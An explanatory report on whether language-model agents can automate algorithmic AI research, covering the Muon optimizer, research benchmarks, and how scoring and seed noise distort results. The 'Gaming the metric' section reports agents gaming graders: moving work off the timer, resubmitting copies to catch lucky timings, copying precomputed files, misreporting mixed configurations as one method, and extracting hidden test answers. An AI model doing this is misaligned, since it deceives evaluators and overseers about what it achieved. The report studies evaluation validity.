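# Can LLM agents automate algorithmic research, and what do small-scale tests of research tasks measure?

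## What algorithmic research is and how a test of it is built

Algorithmic research in artificial intelligence changes a learning method so that a model reaches the same result with less computation, or a better result with the same computation. Designing a new rule for adjusting a network's weights counts as algorithmic research, but buying more chips does not. Until recently people did almost all of this work, and since about 2024 researchers have been testing how much of it agents can do alone. An agent here is a large language model that repeatedly writes code, runs it and reads the output, using tools such as a code editor and a graphics processor (GPU), until it stops or its budget runs out.

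A language model is a neural network with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, the network processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the network predicts the next token better. Developers train the model in two phases. Pre-training uses a huge amount of general text. Post-training then turns the model into a usable product through selected examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, describes pre-training on more than 32 trillion tokens, followed by post-training in which separate specialist models are trained in fields such as mathematics and coding and then merged into one.

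Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOPs, single steps of arithmetic) or GPU-hours (one GPU running for one hour). They usually judge progress by validation loss, the model's average error in predicting text held out of training, so lower is better. Two training runs of the same recipe rarely end at exactly the same loss, because the starting weights and often the order of the data are random. A number called the random seed fixes that randomness. The variation in loss between seeds, called seed noise, can easily look like a small improvement.

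### Muon, from a speed contest to trillion-parameter models

Most of the history of the Muon optimizer is public, which makes it a useful case. An optimizer is the rule that turns the error signal into a change of weights. The signal is the gradient, which gives for every weight the direction and rate at which a small change would alter the loss. For years the standard choice was AdamW, which sets the size of the step for each weight separately, from that weight's own recent gradients. Muon handles a whole matrix of weights at once, in three steps:

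1. Add the new gradient G to a fraction μ of the running total: M_t = μM_{t−1} + G_t.
2. Orthogonalize the total: O_t ≈ UVᵀ, where M_t = UΣVᵀ.
3. Move the weights against the result, by a learning rate η: W_t = W_{t−1} − ηO_t.

The second step is the unusual one. Any matrix can be broken down into a set of directions, each with a strength (the entries of Σ). In the updates of ordinary optimizers, a few directions are far stronger than the rest. Muon sets every strength to roughly 1, so directions that were weak move the weights about as much as those that were strong.

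The Muon optimizer came out of the NanoGPT speedrun, a hobbyists' race. Contestants try to train a network to a validation loss of 3.28 or less on FineWeb, a collection of web text, as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs (Jordan, *modded-nanogpt*). In October 2024, switching from AdamW to Muon raised the training speed by about 35%, and every record for months afterwards used Muon. In *Muon optimizer*, Jordan puts the gain at over 30% in sample efficiency (fewer tokens for the same loss) for under 3% extra clock time. The record has fallen from 45 minutes to 81.2 seconds, which three Yale students reached in May 2026 and describe in *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026).

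The contest model has only 124 million parameters, so nobody knew at first whether Muon would work on much larger models. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), most of them at the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, found in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* that the gains shrank as models and datasets grew. Some weights also kept growing until they put numerical precision at risk. The team added weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step, and rescaled the update for matrices of different shapes. With both changes, Muon matched AdamW with about 52% of the training FLOPs. DeepSeek then used Muon for a model of 1.6 trillion parameters, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 from Zhipu AI as further adopters. PyTorch, a standard software library for training networks, now includes Muon.

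The size of the advantage is disputed. Liu and colleagues' figure is nearly a factor of two. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers* (2025) reports a speedup over AdamW of 1.4 times for models with 100 million parameters, falling to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. These figures come from different set-ups and tuning. Several large labs switched, which suggests that the gain is real but doesn't show how large it is.

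Engineering, as opposed to algorithmic research, makes a given method run correctly and fast. The contest clock measures their combined effect. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* sorts sixteen changes from one stretch of records into method and engineering, and roughly estimates the time each saved. The ten method changes saved about 19 seconds in total, and the six engineering changes about 9. Changing how far back the model looks as training goes on is a method change, while installing a faster program for the same attention calculation is engineering. The two can be hard to separate, though. One of the engineering savings comes from a faster routine for multiplying symmetric matrices, which matters here because Muon's second step produces them.

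### The stages of a research project

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) splits AI research and development into four activities: generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments (including writing the code), running them, and analysing the results. A slightly finer division helps when an agent does the work, and Muon's history has an example of each stage.

Algorithmic research starts with choosing a question and then forming a hypothesis. For Muon, the question was narrowly whether a different optimizer could beat AdamW in the speedrun. Jordan and his collaborators had seen that a few directions dominated the updates of existing optimizers, and they speculated that the rare directions matter for learning and get too little weight. The idea was not entirely new, since other researchers had orthogonalized gradients years earlier, and in at least one case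 a well-tuned standard method had beaten theirs.

The experiment must then give the old method a fair chance. Every optimizer has settings, or hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, and a new method often wins because its inventor tuned it more carefully than the old one. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers* reports that tuning the learning rate alone can make the commonly used AdamW baseline up to twice as fast. The speedrun addresses this problem by giving competitors a reason to tune AdamW well. Muon's steps are slower than AdamW's, so anyone who could tune AdamW to learn as much per token would take the record by switching back to it.

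Implementation requires engineering. The textbook way to orthogonalize a matrix is far too slow, so Muon uses a Newton–Schulz iteration, five rounds of matrix multiplication that push all the strengths towards 1 and add less than 1% to the arithmetic of a typical training run. Muon also needs the full matrix, but large clusters store the optimizer's data in slices spread over many GPUs, so Liu and colleagues wrote a distributed version that gathers the slices first.

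Someone then has to interpret the results, which are noisy and sometimes overstate an improvement. *Tune the Baseline First* (Xin, 2026) re-examined a variant of Muon with a different form of weight decay. When both versions used the same setting, the variant reduced compute by a factor of 1.52. After Xin tuned each version separately, that factor fell to 1.03 and about 90% of the difference in loss disappeared. The remaining difference was real, since the variant won on all four seeds that Xin used to train both versions at the smallest size, and its lead grew with model size. A careless reader could have overestimated the variant from the first comparison or wrongly dismissed it after the second.

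Researchers then decide what to do about the result. When Muon's gains shrank, Moonshot's researchers looked for a cause instead of dropping it. They found that the weights were growing and tried a remedy. More often there is no remedy. The Yale students ran dozens of failed experiments before one took 0.6 seconds off the record. The last step is the write-up, which has to state the claim, show the evidence and let others repeat the work. Moonshot released its code and intermediate models along with its report.

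### The parts of a test

A test of agents covers some of these stages and fixes the rest in advance. Autoresearch, a small program that Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026, has the parts of such a test in nearly their simplest form. The agent edits one file of training code, trains a small language model for five minutes, and checks whether the loss improved. It then keeps or discards the change and starts again (Karpathy, 2026).

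| Part | What it is | In autoresearch |
|---|---|---|
| Task | What the agent has to achieve | Improve the training code of a small language model |
| Baseline | The working method the agent starts from | The supplied code, which already uses Muon and AdamW |
| Metric or grader | The number, or the judge, that decides success | Validation loss in bits per byte, from a file the agent may not edit |
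| Human reference | The human result for comparison | None in the loop itself |
| Model | The language model inside the agent | Whichever one the user picks |
| Scaffold | The software around the model: prompts, tools, memory, subagents, rules for continuing | A page of instructions and an ordinary coding tool |
| Budget | What the agent may spend, in time, tokens, GPU-hours or dollars | Five minutes per experiment on one GPU, about 12 experiments an hour |

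A run is one attempt by one agent at one task, from the first prompt to the final submission. A verifier is a program that scores the submission against a fixed metric, without human judgement. Where no such program exists, people or other models have to grade the work. Testers also differ in elicitation, the effort they put into getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools and budget. A test can also fail because of contamination, which means that the model already has the answer from its training data or the web. Speedrun tasks are vulnerable to this because the winning code is public.

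The parts of a test affect one another. Karpathy warns that results from different hardware can't be compared under a fixed five-minute limit, because the agent finds the best recipe for that machine in that time. The time limit also affects which changes can win. In Moonshot's experiments, Muon without weight decay learned faster at first but fell behind later, so a short enough test would have rejected weight decay, the change that made Muon work at scale.

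### From the benchmarks of 2024 to autoresearch

Newer models have since replaced the ones that took the early tests. CORE-Bench, from September 2024, tested whether agents could reproduce published studies from their code and data. In the essay *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Clark reports that the best score on CORE-Bench's hardest tasks rose from about 21.5% at launch to 95.5% in December 2025. MLE-bench, which uses data-science competitions, and RE-Bench, which gives agents and human experts the same research-engineering problems, date from the same period as CORE-Bench. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) turned the NanoGPT contest into 19 tasks. In each task, the agent gets the previous record's code, sometimes with a hint about the next improvement, and must reproduce that improvement.

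AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, searched for new results instead. In its evolutionary search, a language model proposes changes to programs, a verifier scores the changed programs, and the model then proposes further changes based on the better ones. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists AlphaEvolve among tests with automatic scoring and notes its improvements on mathematical and computing tasks.

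Autoresearch is a simpler loop that anyone with a GPU can run. VentureBeat reported that Karpathy's agent ran 126 experiments in one overnight session and lowered the loss from 0.9979 to 0.9697. In a two-day session, the agent ran about 700 experiments and found about 20 improvements. Together, these improvements cut the time to train a larger but still small model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

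Critics replied that this was AutoML, the automated search over model designs and settings that big labs had used for years. According to Kahn (2026) in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, Karpathy answered that the older methods were hopelessly weak by comparison, since his agent writes arbitrary code, learns from its earlier experiments and has internet access. He has a point about the range of changes the agent can try, but so do the critics, because a person still chose the problem, the metric and the length of each experiment.

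### Why the answer matters

AI companies have said they want to automate their own research. OpenAI aims to have an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, expects a full automated researcher by 2028. Clark sees at least a 60% chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI system will be able to build its own successor with no human involved. Many forecasts of very rapid progress assume that AI systems will improve the methods used to produce the next AI systems, which will then do the research better. Chan and colleagues point out that safety research and public institutions may not speed up to match.

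Whether agents can automate algorithmic research depends heavily on what that research mostly consists of. Clark doubts that AI can yet invent radically new ideas, but argues that it may not have to, because the field mostly advances when people scale something up, see what breaks and fix it, which is largely engineering. Kirgis and colleagues object that an agent can't learn from optimizing a score which hypotheses to consider, what evidence would settle a question, or when to start over. Muon gives some support to both views. Repairing it with weight decay looks a lot like the engineering Clark describes, but the idea of orthogonalizing the update didn't come from any existing score.

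People often merge three questions about what agents can do in research. The first is whether they can do the engineering, such as turning a written description of Muon's three steps into code that runs correctly on a large cluster. Chan and colleagues observe that existing benchmarks mainly cover this kind of work. The second is whether agents can improve a given metric, as in the speedrun, where the baseline and target are already set and every attempt gets a clear score. Autoresearch was an early demonstration that they can, for small models. The third and hardest is whether agents can carry a project from question to finding. For Muon, that meant suspecting that the optimizer was worth changing, noticing that the gain faded with size, working out why, and knowing when the evidence was good enough to publish. Kirgis and colleagues found that the answers can differ within a single project.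 Their agents completed all the engineering on two unpublished research questions without human help, but the researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected both of the resulting papers.

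## Tasks with an automatic score, and when a gain is real

A common way to build a research task with an automatic score is to take a published paper, delete its new method from the code, and ask an agent to beat what remains. The paper has already shown that an improvement exists, and its evaluation program can measure whether the agent has found one. But the score alone doesn't show whether the gain came from a new idea, a known method, luck or cheating.

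### From a withheld method to a number

In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) built five such tasks from papers accepted at leading conferences in 2025. A language model and filters narrowed 1,387 candidates to 90 with public code, an objective metric and modest hardware needs, and the team picked the final five by hand. One paper concerns continual learning, in which a model must learn new classes without forgetting the old ones. Another concerns time-series explanation, which identifies the measurements that led a model to its prediction.

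For each paper, the team kept the datasets, the evaluation program and the older methods, and removed everything belonging to the paper's new method. They put the removed method back to check that it reproduced the published score, and searched the stripped code for leftover hints. An agent starts with this code, a description of the goal, and a results table with blanks for its own method. It can run the grader at any time. The five tasks contain 39 sub-tasks, mostly the same problem on different datasets, and each task has one primary sub-task. In the main experiment, the agent had 12 hours, one GPU and $10 worth of model calls per run. It could search the web, but only up to October 2024, and the team blocked 160 addresses connected with the papers.

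An agent built on GPT-5 attempted each task three times. Only one of the 15 runs beat the strongest supplied baseline on the primary sub-task, and the agent completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. The successful run was on time-series explanation, where the paper uses two versions of its main measure. The agent scored 0.589 on one version, above both the baseline's 0.448 and the paper's own 0.463. It scored 0.525 on the other, below the baseline's 0.573. The 11.5% improvement that Garikaparthi and colleagues report is the average of a 31% gain on the first version and an 8% loss on the second. If success had required beating the baseline on both versions, no run would have succeeded.

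Their normalized score can be close to 1 even when the agent does worse than the supplied baseline. The score divides the agent's result by that of the withheld method, so 1 means that the agent matched that method. The best continual-learning run reached 0.94, while the baseline gets about 0.99 on the same scale.

In some extra runs, the team gave the agent a short description of the withheld method to test whether it lacked ideas or failed to carry them out. It still didn't beat the baselines. On continual learning, its accuracy was 78.5%, against 86.8% for the baseline. On a reinforcement-learning task, the agent correctly identified the need to train a generator of artificial experience, but its generator never produced any data. The agent kept predicting that results would improve, and finished with an average return of 71, against 3,395 for the baseline. For this 2025 model, execution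 was probably a bigger obstacle than a lack of ideas.

### Crediting the method

An agent can beat a baseline without improving the method, for example by using a bigger network or tuning settings that would have helped the old method just as much. In *MLS-Bench*, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent both in 140 tasks from 12 areas of machine learning.

In each task, the agent may edit only the part of the code under study. On an optimizer task, for example, it may change the learning-rate schedule, which is part of the method, but it can't freely change the batch size or the number of passes over the data. Where the agent can alter the network itself, the evaluator counts the parameters and rejects models over a limit. To decide how much code to make editable, Lyu and colleagues re-implemented strong existing methods inside the editable region and checked that each reached its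 published performance. If one fell short, they revised the task, because a region too restrictive for known methods could also have ruled out good new ones.

The verifier scores each submission in at least three settings, such as different datasets or model sizes. Where full-scale training was too expensive, the team used a smaller version, provided that the known methods still ranked in their published order. This condition is sensible, but it can't guarantee that a new method's gain will persist at a larger scale. Muon's lead, for example, at first shrank at larger scale.

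The scoring rule puts every metric on one scale, where the worst baseline gets 0 and the best gets 0.5. Take a metric with a natural maximum b, such as accuracy. If the worst baseline reaches f and the best reaches r, a result x scores

s = ((x − f) / (b − f))^γ, with γ set so that x = r gives 0.5.

If the worst baseline has 70% accuracy and the best has 90%, γ is about 1.71 and a submission with 95% accuracy scores 0.73. Metrics without a maximum follow a flattening curve, on which a submission scores 0.8 if its lead over the worst baseline is twice the best baseline's lead. Agents can therefore earn credit for beating the human methods. The verifier takes the geometric mean across settings, which lowers the score when results are uneven. Scores of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.1 give 0.37 instead of the ordinary average of 0.5, and a zero in one setting makes the whole score zero.

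In the main experiment, each agent had 20 actions and three tests before its final submission. It could read the full code of the baselines but not search the web. On a 100-point version of the scale, the best human methods averaged 42.6, which is below 50 because different methods win in different settings. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 36.0, Gemini 3.1 Pro 34.9 and GPT-5.4 27.8. On the optimization and theory tasks, however, all three models beat the human score of 41.3, and Opus 4.6 scored 50.1. All three models now have stronger successors, so these results show the overall gap as of early 2026.

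When Lyu and colleagues removed the limit on parameters, some agents beat the best human method by enlarging the model. Letting agents edit more of the code made results worse, because they made irrelevant changes.

More search didn't solve the problem either. The team ran an evolutionary search program, OpenEvolve, with two of a task's three settings visible and the third hidden. Scores on the visible settings held steady or rose while scores on the hidden one fell, so the search was overfitting to the visible settings. In another experiment, on five pre-training tasks, agents could choose how to divide their compute between small and large trial runs, and only GPT-5.4 improved. Lyu and colleagues conclude that agents lack judgment about which experiments to run, though five tasks are weak evidence.

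### Invention or skilled reuse

Even a real improvement to the method may rest on someone else's idea. MLS-Bench limits this by supplying the strongest known methods as baselines, so an agent that remembers one of them can at best tie. PreTrainBench, from December 2026, lets an agent look up published work on the internet, as a human engineer would. It gives the agent 16 H100 GPUs for 24 hours, so one run can use 384 GPU-hours, more than half of what Lyu and colleagues need for all 140 of their tasks.

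An agent that scores well under such conditions may have invented something, or it may have combined good public recipes. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, give an idea of how much such combining could achieve. They trained small models on combinations of public model recipes and public datasets, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOPs, the improvement in data was equivalent to using 12.0 times as much compute, and the improvement in recipes to using 3.7 times as much. An agent that started from an old set-up could get much of both gains by reading and downloading public work. Most of its progress would then come from better data, without any change to the learning method.

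This arguably still counts as success, because choosing recipes that work together and getting them running before a deadline is a large part of what research engineers do, and agents have struggled with it. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, 2026), an earlier benchmark from the same group as PreTrainBench, tests whether agents can post-train language models. The best agent scored 23.2%, against 51.1% for the versions post-trained by the models' own developers, who presumably had far larger budgets. But reuse can only bring an agent up to the level of the best published work. Forecasts in which AI systems speed up AI progress depend on agents that also add to that work.

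Most of the evidence from closed tests suggests that agents recombine existing methods. Experts who read the MLS-Bench submissions found that agents usually mixed parts of the baselines and presented the mixture as new. Few components were actually new, and the agents seldom explained why these should help. Lyu and colleagues also measured how closely each submission's code resembled each baseline. Submissions that resembled stronger baselines tended to score higher, and this link was clearest for the three weakest models.

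ResearchGym has a similar pattern. Garikaparthi and colleagues examined more than 20 continual-learning runs and found the same template under many names, which combined small add-on weight matrices with a penalty for changing weights important to earlier tasks. The exception was the winning run on time-series explanation, where the agent found a method different from the one the team had withheld.

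Access to the literature may matter less than it seems, at least for the models of early 2026. When Lyu and colleagues gave agents web search or detailed derivations from the baseline papers, the gains were modest and no larger than those from ordinary trial and error. To score well, an agent with internet access still has to recognize which recipe fits and make it work.

Human inventions aren't always strictly new either. The Muon optimizer, for example, had forerunners. Recording where an agent's idea had appeared before is therefore more informative than labeling it new or old. Copying last month's winner of the same contest is a much smaller achievement than noticing that a technique from another field would help.

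### What the scoring rule throws away

A verifier can also measure a result well but discard most of the information. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, re-scored released runs from eight benchmarks to see how much information the usual scoring rules lose. Most agent benchmarks reduce a run to pass or fail. In one task from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line problems, the agent must speed up a slow database query. The test measures the query's running time, compares it with a threshold and discards the measured time.

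Pass/fail scores are too coarse to rank good agents. SWE-bench Verified consists of real software problems from open-source projects. Its top ten agents score within 3.6 percentage points of one another, but the benchmark can reliably detect only differences of about 6.3 points or more. The tests also accept some wrong solutions. For the median agent, stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the solutions that the ordinary tests had accepted. When Dong and colleagues corrected for this, 8 of 18 neighbouring pairs in the ranking changed places. Deleting the same share of passes at random had about the same effect, so the order of close neighbours was already noise before the correction.

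Scores capped at a human reference can also hide differences between models. ALE-Bench consists of 40 programming contests in which entrants try to maximize a numerical score. Nearly half of the agents' runs beat the median human contestant. When runs are scored only on whether they beat that median, the top ten models are statistically indistinguishable, and partial credit for runs below it doesn't help separate them. Credit for the margin above the median splits the ten models into three distinct groups, based on the same runs.

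Raising the bar looks like the obvious remedy, but it mainly moves the blind spot. With the contest winner as the bar, the newest models fell into two groups, while 89% of the older models scored zero on every problem. Dong and colleagues propose a graded score instead. If J is the measured quantity, such as training time, then

s = log(J / J_base) / log(J_ref / J_base), kept between 0 and 3.

Here J_base is the baseline's result and J_ref is the human reference's. Suppose the baseline takes 100 minutes and the reference takes 50. An agent that gets the time down to 60 minutes scores 0.74, and one that gets it down to 25 minutes scores 2, because each halving of the time adds the same amount to the score. A pass/fail rule would give them 0 and 1. A submission that fails a separate validity check scores 0 however fast it is.

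The table shows how many groups each rule could separate the top ten models into on each of four benchmarks (SWE-fficiency had only seven models). AlgoTune and SWE-fficiency both reward agents for making programs faster.

| Benchmark | Runs that beat the reference | Groups with pass/fail | Groups with credit up to the reference | Groups with credit beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | 47.8% | 1 | 1 | 3 |
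| AlgoTune | 70.6% | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency | 36.3% | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| MLE-bench | 10.8% | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Graded credit isn't always better than pass/fail. On MLE-bench, where agents seldom beat the reference, pass/fail separated the models more finely. The margin matters once agents regularly beat the human result, which is the aim of algorithmic research. Dong and colleagues re-ran 13 Terminal-Bench tasks and reported the measurements that the tests normally discard. Three models tied on passes overall, but on one task that all three passed every time, Claude Opus 5 typically made the program 10.9 times faster, while the other two made it 1.3 times faster.

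### Selection from noise

Finer scores make it easier to mistake luck for progress. Suppose an agent tries 100 changes to a training recipe, none of which has any effect, and trains once with each. Seed noise will still spread the results out. Let σ be the standard deviation of that noise, which is roughly how far a typical run lands from the average, and assume that the noise follows a bell curve. The agent then picks the best result. For n useless changes, the expected lead of the best one over the baseline's true average, in units of σ, is

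E(n) = ∫ z · n · φ(z) · Φ(z)^(n−1) dz,

where φ is the bell curve and Φ(z) is the probability that a single run lands below z. For n = 10 this gives 1.5, for n = 100 it gives 2.5, and for n = 700 about 3.1. A single useless change has only a 2.3% chance of looking more than 2σ better than the baseline. Among 100 of them, the chance that at least one does so is 90%.

Noise can also hide a real improvement. If one of the 100 changes raises the true score by 1σ and the other 99 have no effect, the useful change gets the highest measured score only about 8% of the time.

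A loop like autoresearch, which keeps a change after one good training run, is exposed to this. Karpathy's overnight session lowered the loss by 0.0282 in 126 experiments. By the same arithmetic, luck alone would explain a fall of that size only if σ were about 0.011, which anyone can check by training the unchanged code a few times. His two-day session gave stronger evidence, because its improvements also sped up the training of a larger model, in new runs that had played no part in choosing the changes. Some of the roughly 20 changes may still have been useless, because the new runs tested all of them together.

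One remedy is to train every candidate with several seeds and compare the averages. With k seeds, the noise in each average shrinks to σ/√k. The best of 100 useless changes then appears to improve the score by 1.25σ on average with four seeds, and by 0.63σ with 16. But testing 100 candidates with 16 seeds each requires 1,600 training runs, and some bias remains because the agent still picks the highest average, which is partly luck.

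Fresh revalidation takes fewer training runs, 120 in total, and removes the bias. The agent uses single runs only to choose a candidate, discards that candidate's score, and then trains both the candidate and the baseline again with new seeds. A useless candidate now has an expected lead of zero, because its earlier luck doesn't affect the new runs. With ten new runs for each, the standard error of the difference is σ√(1/10 + 1/10), or about 0.45σ, so a useless change would come out at least 1σ ahead only about 1% of the time.

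Revalidation is easy to spoil. If the agent averages the lucky first score with nine new ones, 0.25σ of the lucky lead remains. If it revalidates one candidate after another until something passes, it is again selecting for lucky scores. With ten useless candidates and the 1σ threshold, there is about a 12% chance that at least one passes. Testers should therefore fix the number of candidates in advance, or require a larger lead when there are more of them.

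Existing tests do some of this. MLS-Bench requires several seeds on tasks with noisy scores, and Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* lists each model's best validated result. Lyu and colleagues used the same seeds in all runs, which makes results repeatable, but a change may still suit those seeds by luck. An agent with only three tests per run has little opportunity to exploit the fixed seeds.

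Scores also vary between runs of the same agent. On ResearchGym's continual learning task, the GPT-5 agent averaged 31% accuracy over three runs, but its best run reached 80%. Most of the difference probably came from the code, since the agent wrote a new program each time and some barely worked. Retraining the best program with new seeds would show whether its 80% was real, but finding out how often the agent can write such a program would require more runs of the agent.

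### Gaming the metric

Rerunning a program with fresh seeds doesn't correct the score if an agent has changed what the score measures. The CIFAR speedrun is a contest to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, as fast as possible on one A100 GPU. In 2026, testers gave Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 five runs each, with 100 million tokens per run and no internet access. Fable 5 started from the record, a 1.98-second program by Hiverge, and made it 22.0% faster according to the automatic timer. The testers then removed the illegitimate changes from its best run, timed the result 200 times and got 1.828 seconds, a real improvement of 7.6%.

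That improvement came mainly from progressive resizing, training on shrunken images at first and on full-size ones later. Entrants in speed contests on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, had used the technique for years, but it had never appeared in the public CIFAR records. The result therefore falls between invention and reuse. Fable 5 arrived at some form of the technique in four of its five runs.

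Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 couldn't improve on the record. Both considered progressive resizing but never tried it. Starting from an older and slower program by Jordan, they cut the measured time by about 23%, mostly by shortening the training schedule. But the testers had lengthened that schedule beforehand so that the starting code would reliably reach 94%, and much of the apparent progress may have come from undoing that change.

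Fable 5 gamed the timer in several ways. It moved the preparation of the training images to a stage that the clock didn't cover. It also made the program wait for 60 untimed seconds so that the GPU could cool down, which saved about 9 milliseconds. Its most instructive trick was deliberate selection from noise. The verifier pooled all timings of identical code, which should have stopped an agent from resubmitting a program until it got a lucky time. But in one run, Fable 5 submitted copies with trivial differences, so each counted as a new program and had a new chance of running on a fast machine. In another run, it searched for fast machines in a similar way for about 60 rounds.

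In its notes, the model distinguished such tricks from "genuine" speedups. It often turned to them after it had declared its work finished and the scaffold had automatically prompted it to keep improving. The cheating rate may therefore depend partly on the instruction to continue. For the final comparison, the testers counted every program's preparation time, used one type of machine and averaged the results over many machines of that type.

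Garikaparthi and colleagues found cruder cases in ResearchGym when they ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the model Opus 4.5. On one task, the agent searched the disk, found files that earlier runs had computed, and copied them into its own folder. On a task about matching images with text, it tested one configuration that worked only from image to text and another that worked only from text to image, then reported the good score from each as the result of a single method. The team discarded this result. The grader had computed each number correctly, so only someone who checked how the agent got them could see the problem.

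Testers who detect cheating still have to decide how to count it, and that decision can affect the result more than anything else. METR, an organization that evaluates advanced AI models, faced this problem in June 2026 when it measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that it completes half of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In another it built exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

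METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. If they count as successes, the estimate is over 270 hours. Discarding them gives an estimate of 71 hours, but leaves no data for several of the informative long tasks, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours.

None of these rules measures what the model could have done without cheating. It may have been able to solve some of the tasks it cheated on, in which case 11.3 hours is too low. Counting exploits as solutions clearly overstates its ability. All three estimates also count any successful cheat that METR missed as a success. METR did not treat any of the figures as a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend when it judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and development.

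## How run length and compute change the result

Tests of research agents usually stop after a day or less. The ResearchGym agent had 12 hours, and PreTrainBench allows 24. Such limits keep a test affordable, but a low score may mean only that the run ended too soon. The best public evidence on how much run length matters is Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026. The company, which sells computing power, made 153 runs with 18 models and let the most promising runs continue for days, in one case for more than a week.

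### Eight days on the optimizer speedrun

The agents worked on a variant of the NanoGPT contest that counts training steps instead of seconds. Faster code doesn't improve the score, so an agent has to make the network learn more from each step. The network's size and the target loss of 3.28 are unchanged. Each agent had a machine with eight H200 GPUs, a training script, a rulebook and an instruction to keep going without asking for help. It knew that a better method existed, but it had no internet access. Prime Intellect suspected that agents in its earlier experiments had few new ideas because they focused on entries people had already submitted.

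To claim a record, an agent must train its recipe eight times on fixed seeds, and the average loss must be below 3.27859. Prime Intellect set this bar slightly under 3.28 so that a recipe would pass by luck only about once in a thousand claims. If the noise follows a bell curve, that rate puts the bar about 3.1 standard errors below 3.28. Averaging eight runs shrinks the noise by a factor of √8, so the margin of 0.00141 implies seed noise of about 0.0013 for a single run.

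The number of training runs is fixed because some models had previously exploited their freedom to choose it. Prime Intellect also had a language model audit every run hourly, and stopped the audits after hundreds of reports found no cheating. As in MLS-Bench, a recipe may still do well on the fixed seeds by luck.

Under this rule the starting recipe needs 3,290 steps, and the best human entry stands at 2,600. For an agent whose best validated recipe needs s steps,

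share of gap closed = (3,290 − s) / (3,290 − 2,600).

After 24 hours, Claude Fable 5 had reached 3,010 steps, closing 41% of the gap (280 of 690 steps). After 8.7 days, it had reached 2,726 steps, closing 82% (564 of 690).

The measure may slightly understate the agents' progress. The contest's organizers had accepted the starting recipe at 3,250 steps, but it needed 40 more to pass Prime Intellect's stricter rule. The human figure of 2,600 comes from a claim that was still awaiting acceptance. If the human recipe also needed 40 more steps, Fable 5 would have closed 87% of the gap.

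The table shows eight of the results Prime Intellect lists. The result for Kimi K3 uses Prime Intellect's own scaffold, with which the model did somewhat better than with its maker's scaffold.

| Model | Steps at 24 hours | Gap closed | Final steps | Gap closed | Days | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3,010 | 41% | 2,726 | 82% | 8.7 | 811 |
| Opus 5 | 3,045 | 36% | 2,920 | 54% | 2.9 | 292 |
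| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 24% | 2,930 | 52% | 3.6 | not given |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 16% | 3,018 | 39% | 3.0 | 427 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 19% | 3,042 | 36% | 6.1 | 963 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 3,100 | 28% | 3,058 | 34% | 3.4 | 509 |
| Sonnet 5 | 3,120 | 25% | 3,105 | 27% | 2.0 | 213 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 3,240 | 7% | 3,232 | 8% | 3.7 | 489 |

### What a one-day test would have missed

A one-day test would have recorded about half of Fable 5's total gain. Fable 5 gained 280 steps on the first day and another 284 afterwards, at about 37 a day. Opus 4.8 gained more on its second and third days combined (162 steps) than on its first (110). Sonnet 5 gained 170 steps on the first day and only 15 on the second.

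A short test can therefore rank models in the wrong order. Sonnet 5 was 60 steps ahead of Opus 4.8 after 24 hours but finished 87 steps behind. Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam*, another benchmark of open-ended machine-learning research, argues more generally that an agent that starts behind but uses feedback well may overtake one that improves more slowly.

The Sonnet example isn't a very clean comparison, though, because Opus 4.8 ran for a day longer, and two runs of the same model with the same scaffold typically end up about 54 steps apart after 24 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol Pro is a better comparison. It led Opus 4.8 by 80 steps after a day and finished 40 steps behind it, despite running for longer. Even that final difference is small enough to be noise. There is fairly good evidence that one day was enough to identify the two leaders, Fable 5 and Opus 5, but not enough to rank the models below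 them. Opus 4.8 was tenth after a day and fifth at the end.

For most models, Prime Intellect launched at least three runs, compared them after about 24 hours and continued only the best. This makes the 24-hour figures better than those of a typical run. If results follow a bell curve and two runs differ by 54 steps on average, the standard deviation is about 48 steps, and the best of three runs should be about 40 steps better than the average run. Nobody knows whether the discarded runs would have caught up, as Opus 4.8 did.

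The final figures also come from runs of very different lengths, and several were still going when Prime Intellect published. Fable 5 finished 194 steps ahead of Opus 5, but it ran for three times as long. At 24 hours the two were 35 steps apart, which is less than the usual difference between two runs of the same model. Fable 5 kept improving for a week, but Opus 5 might have done the same with as much time.

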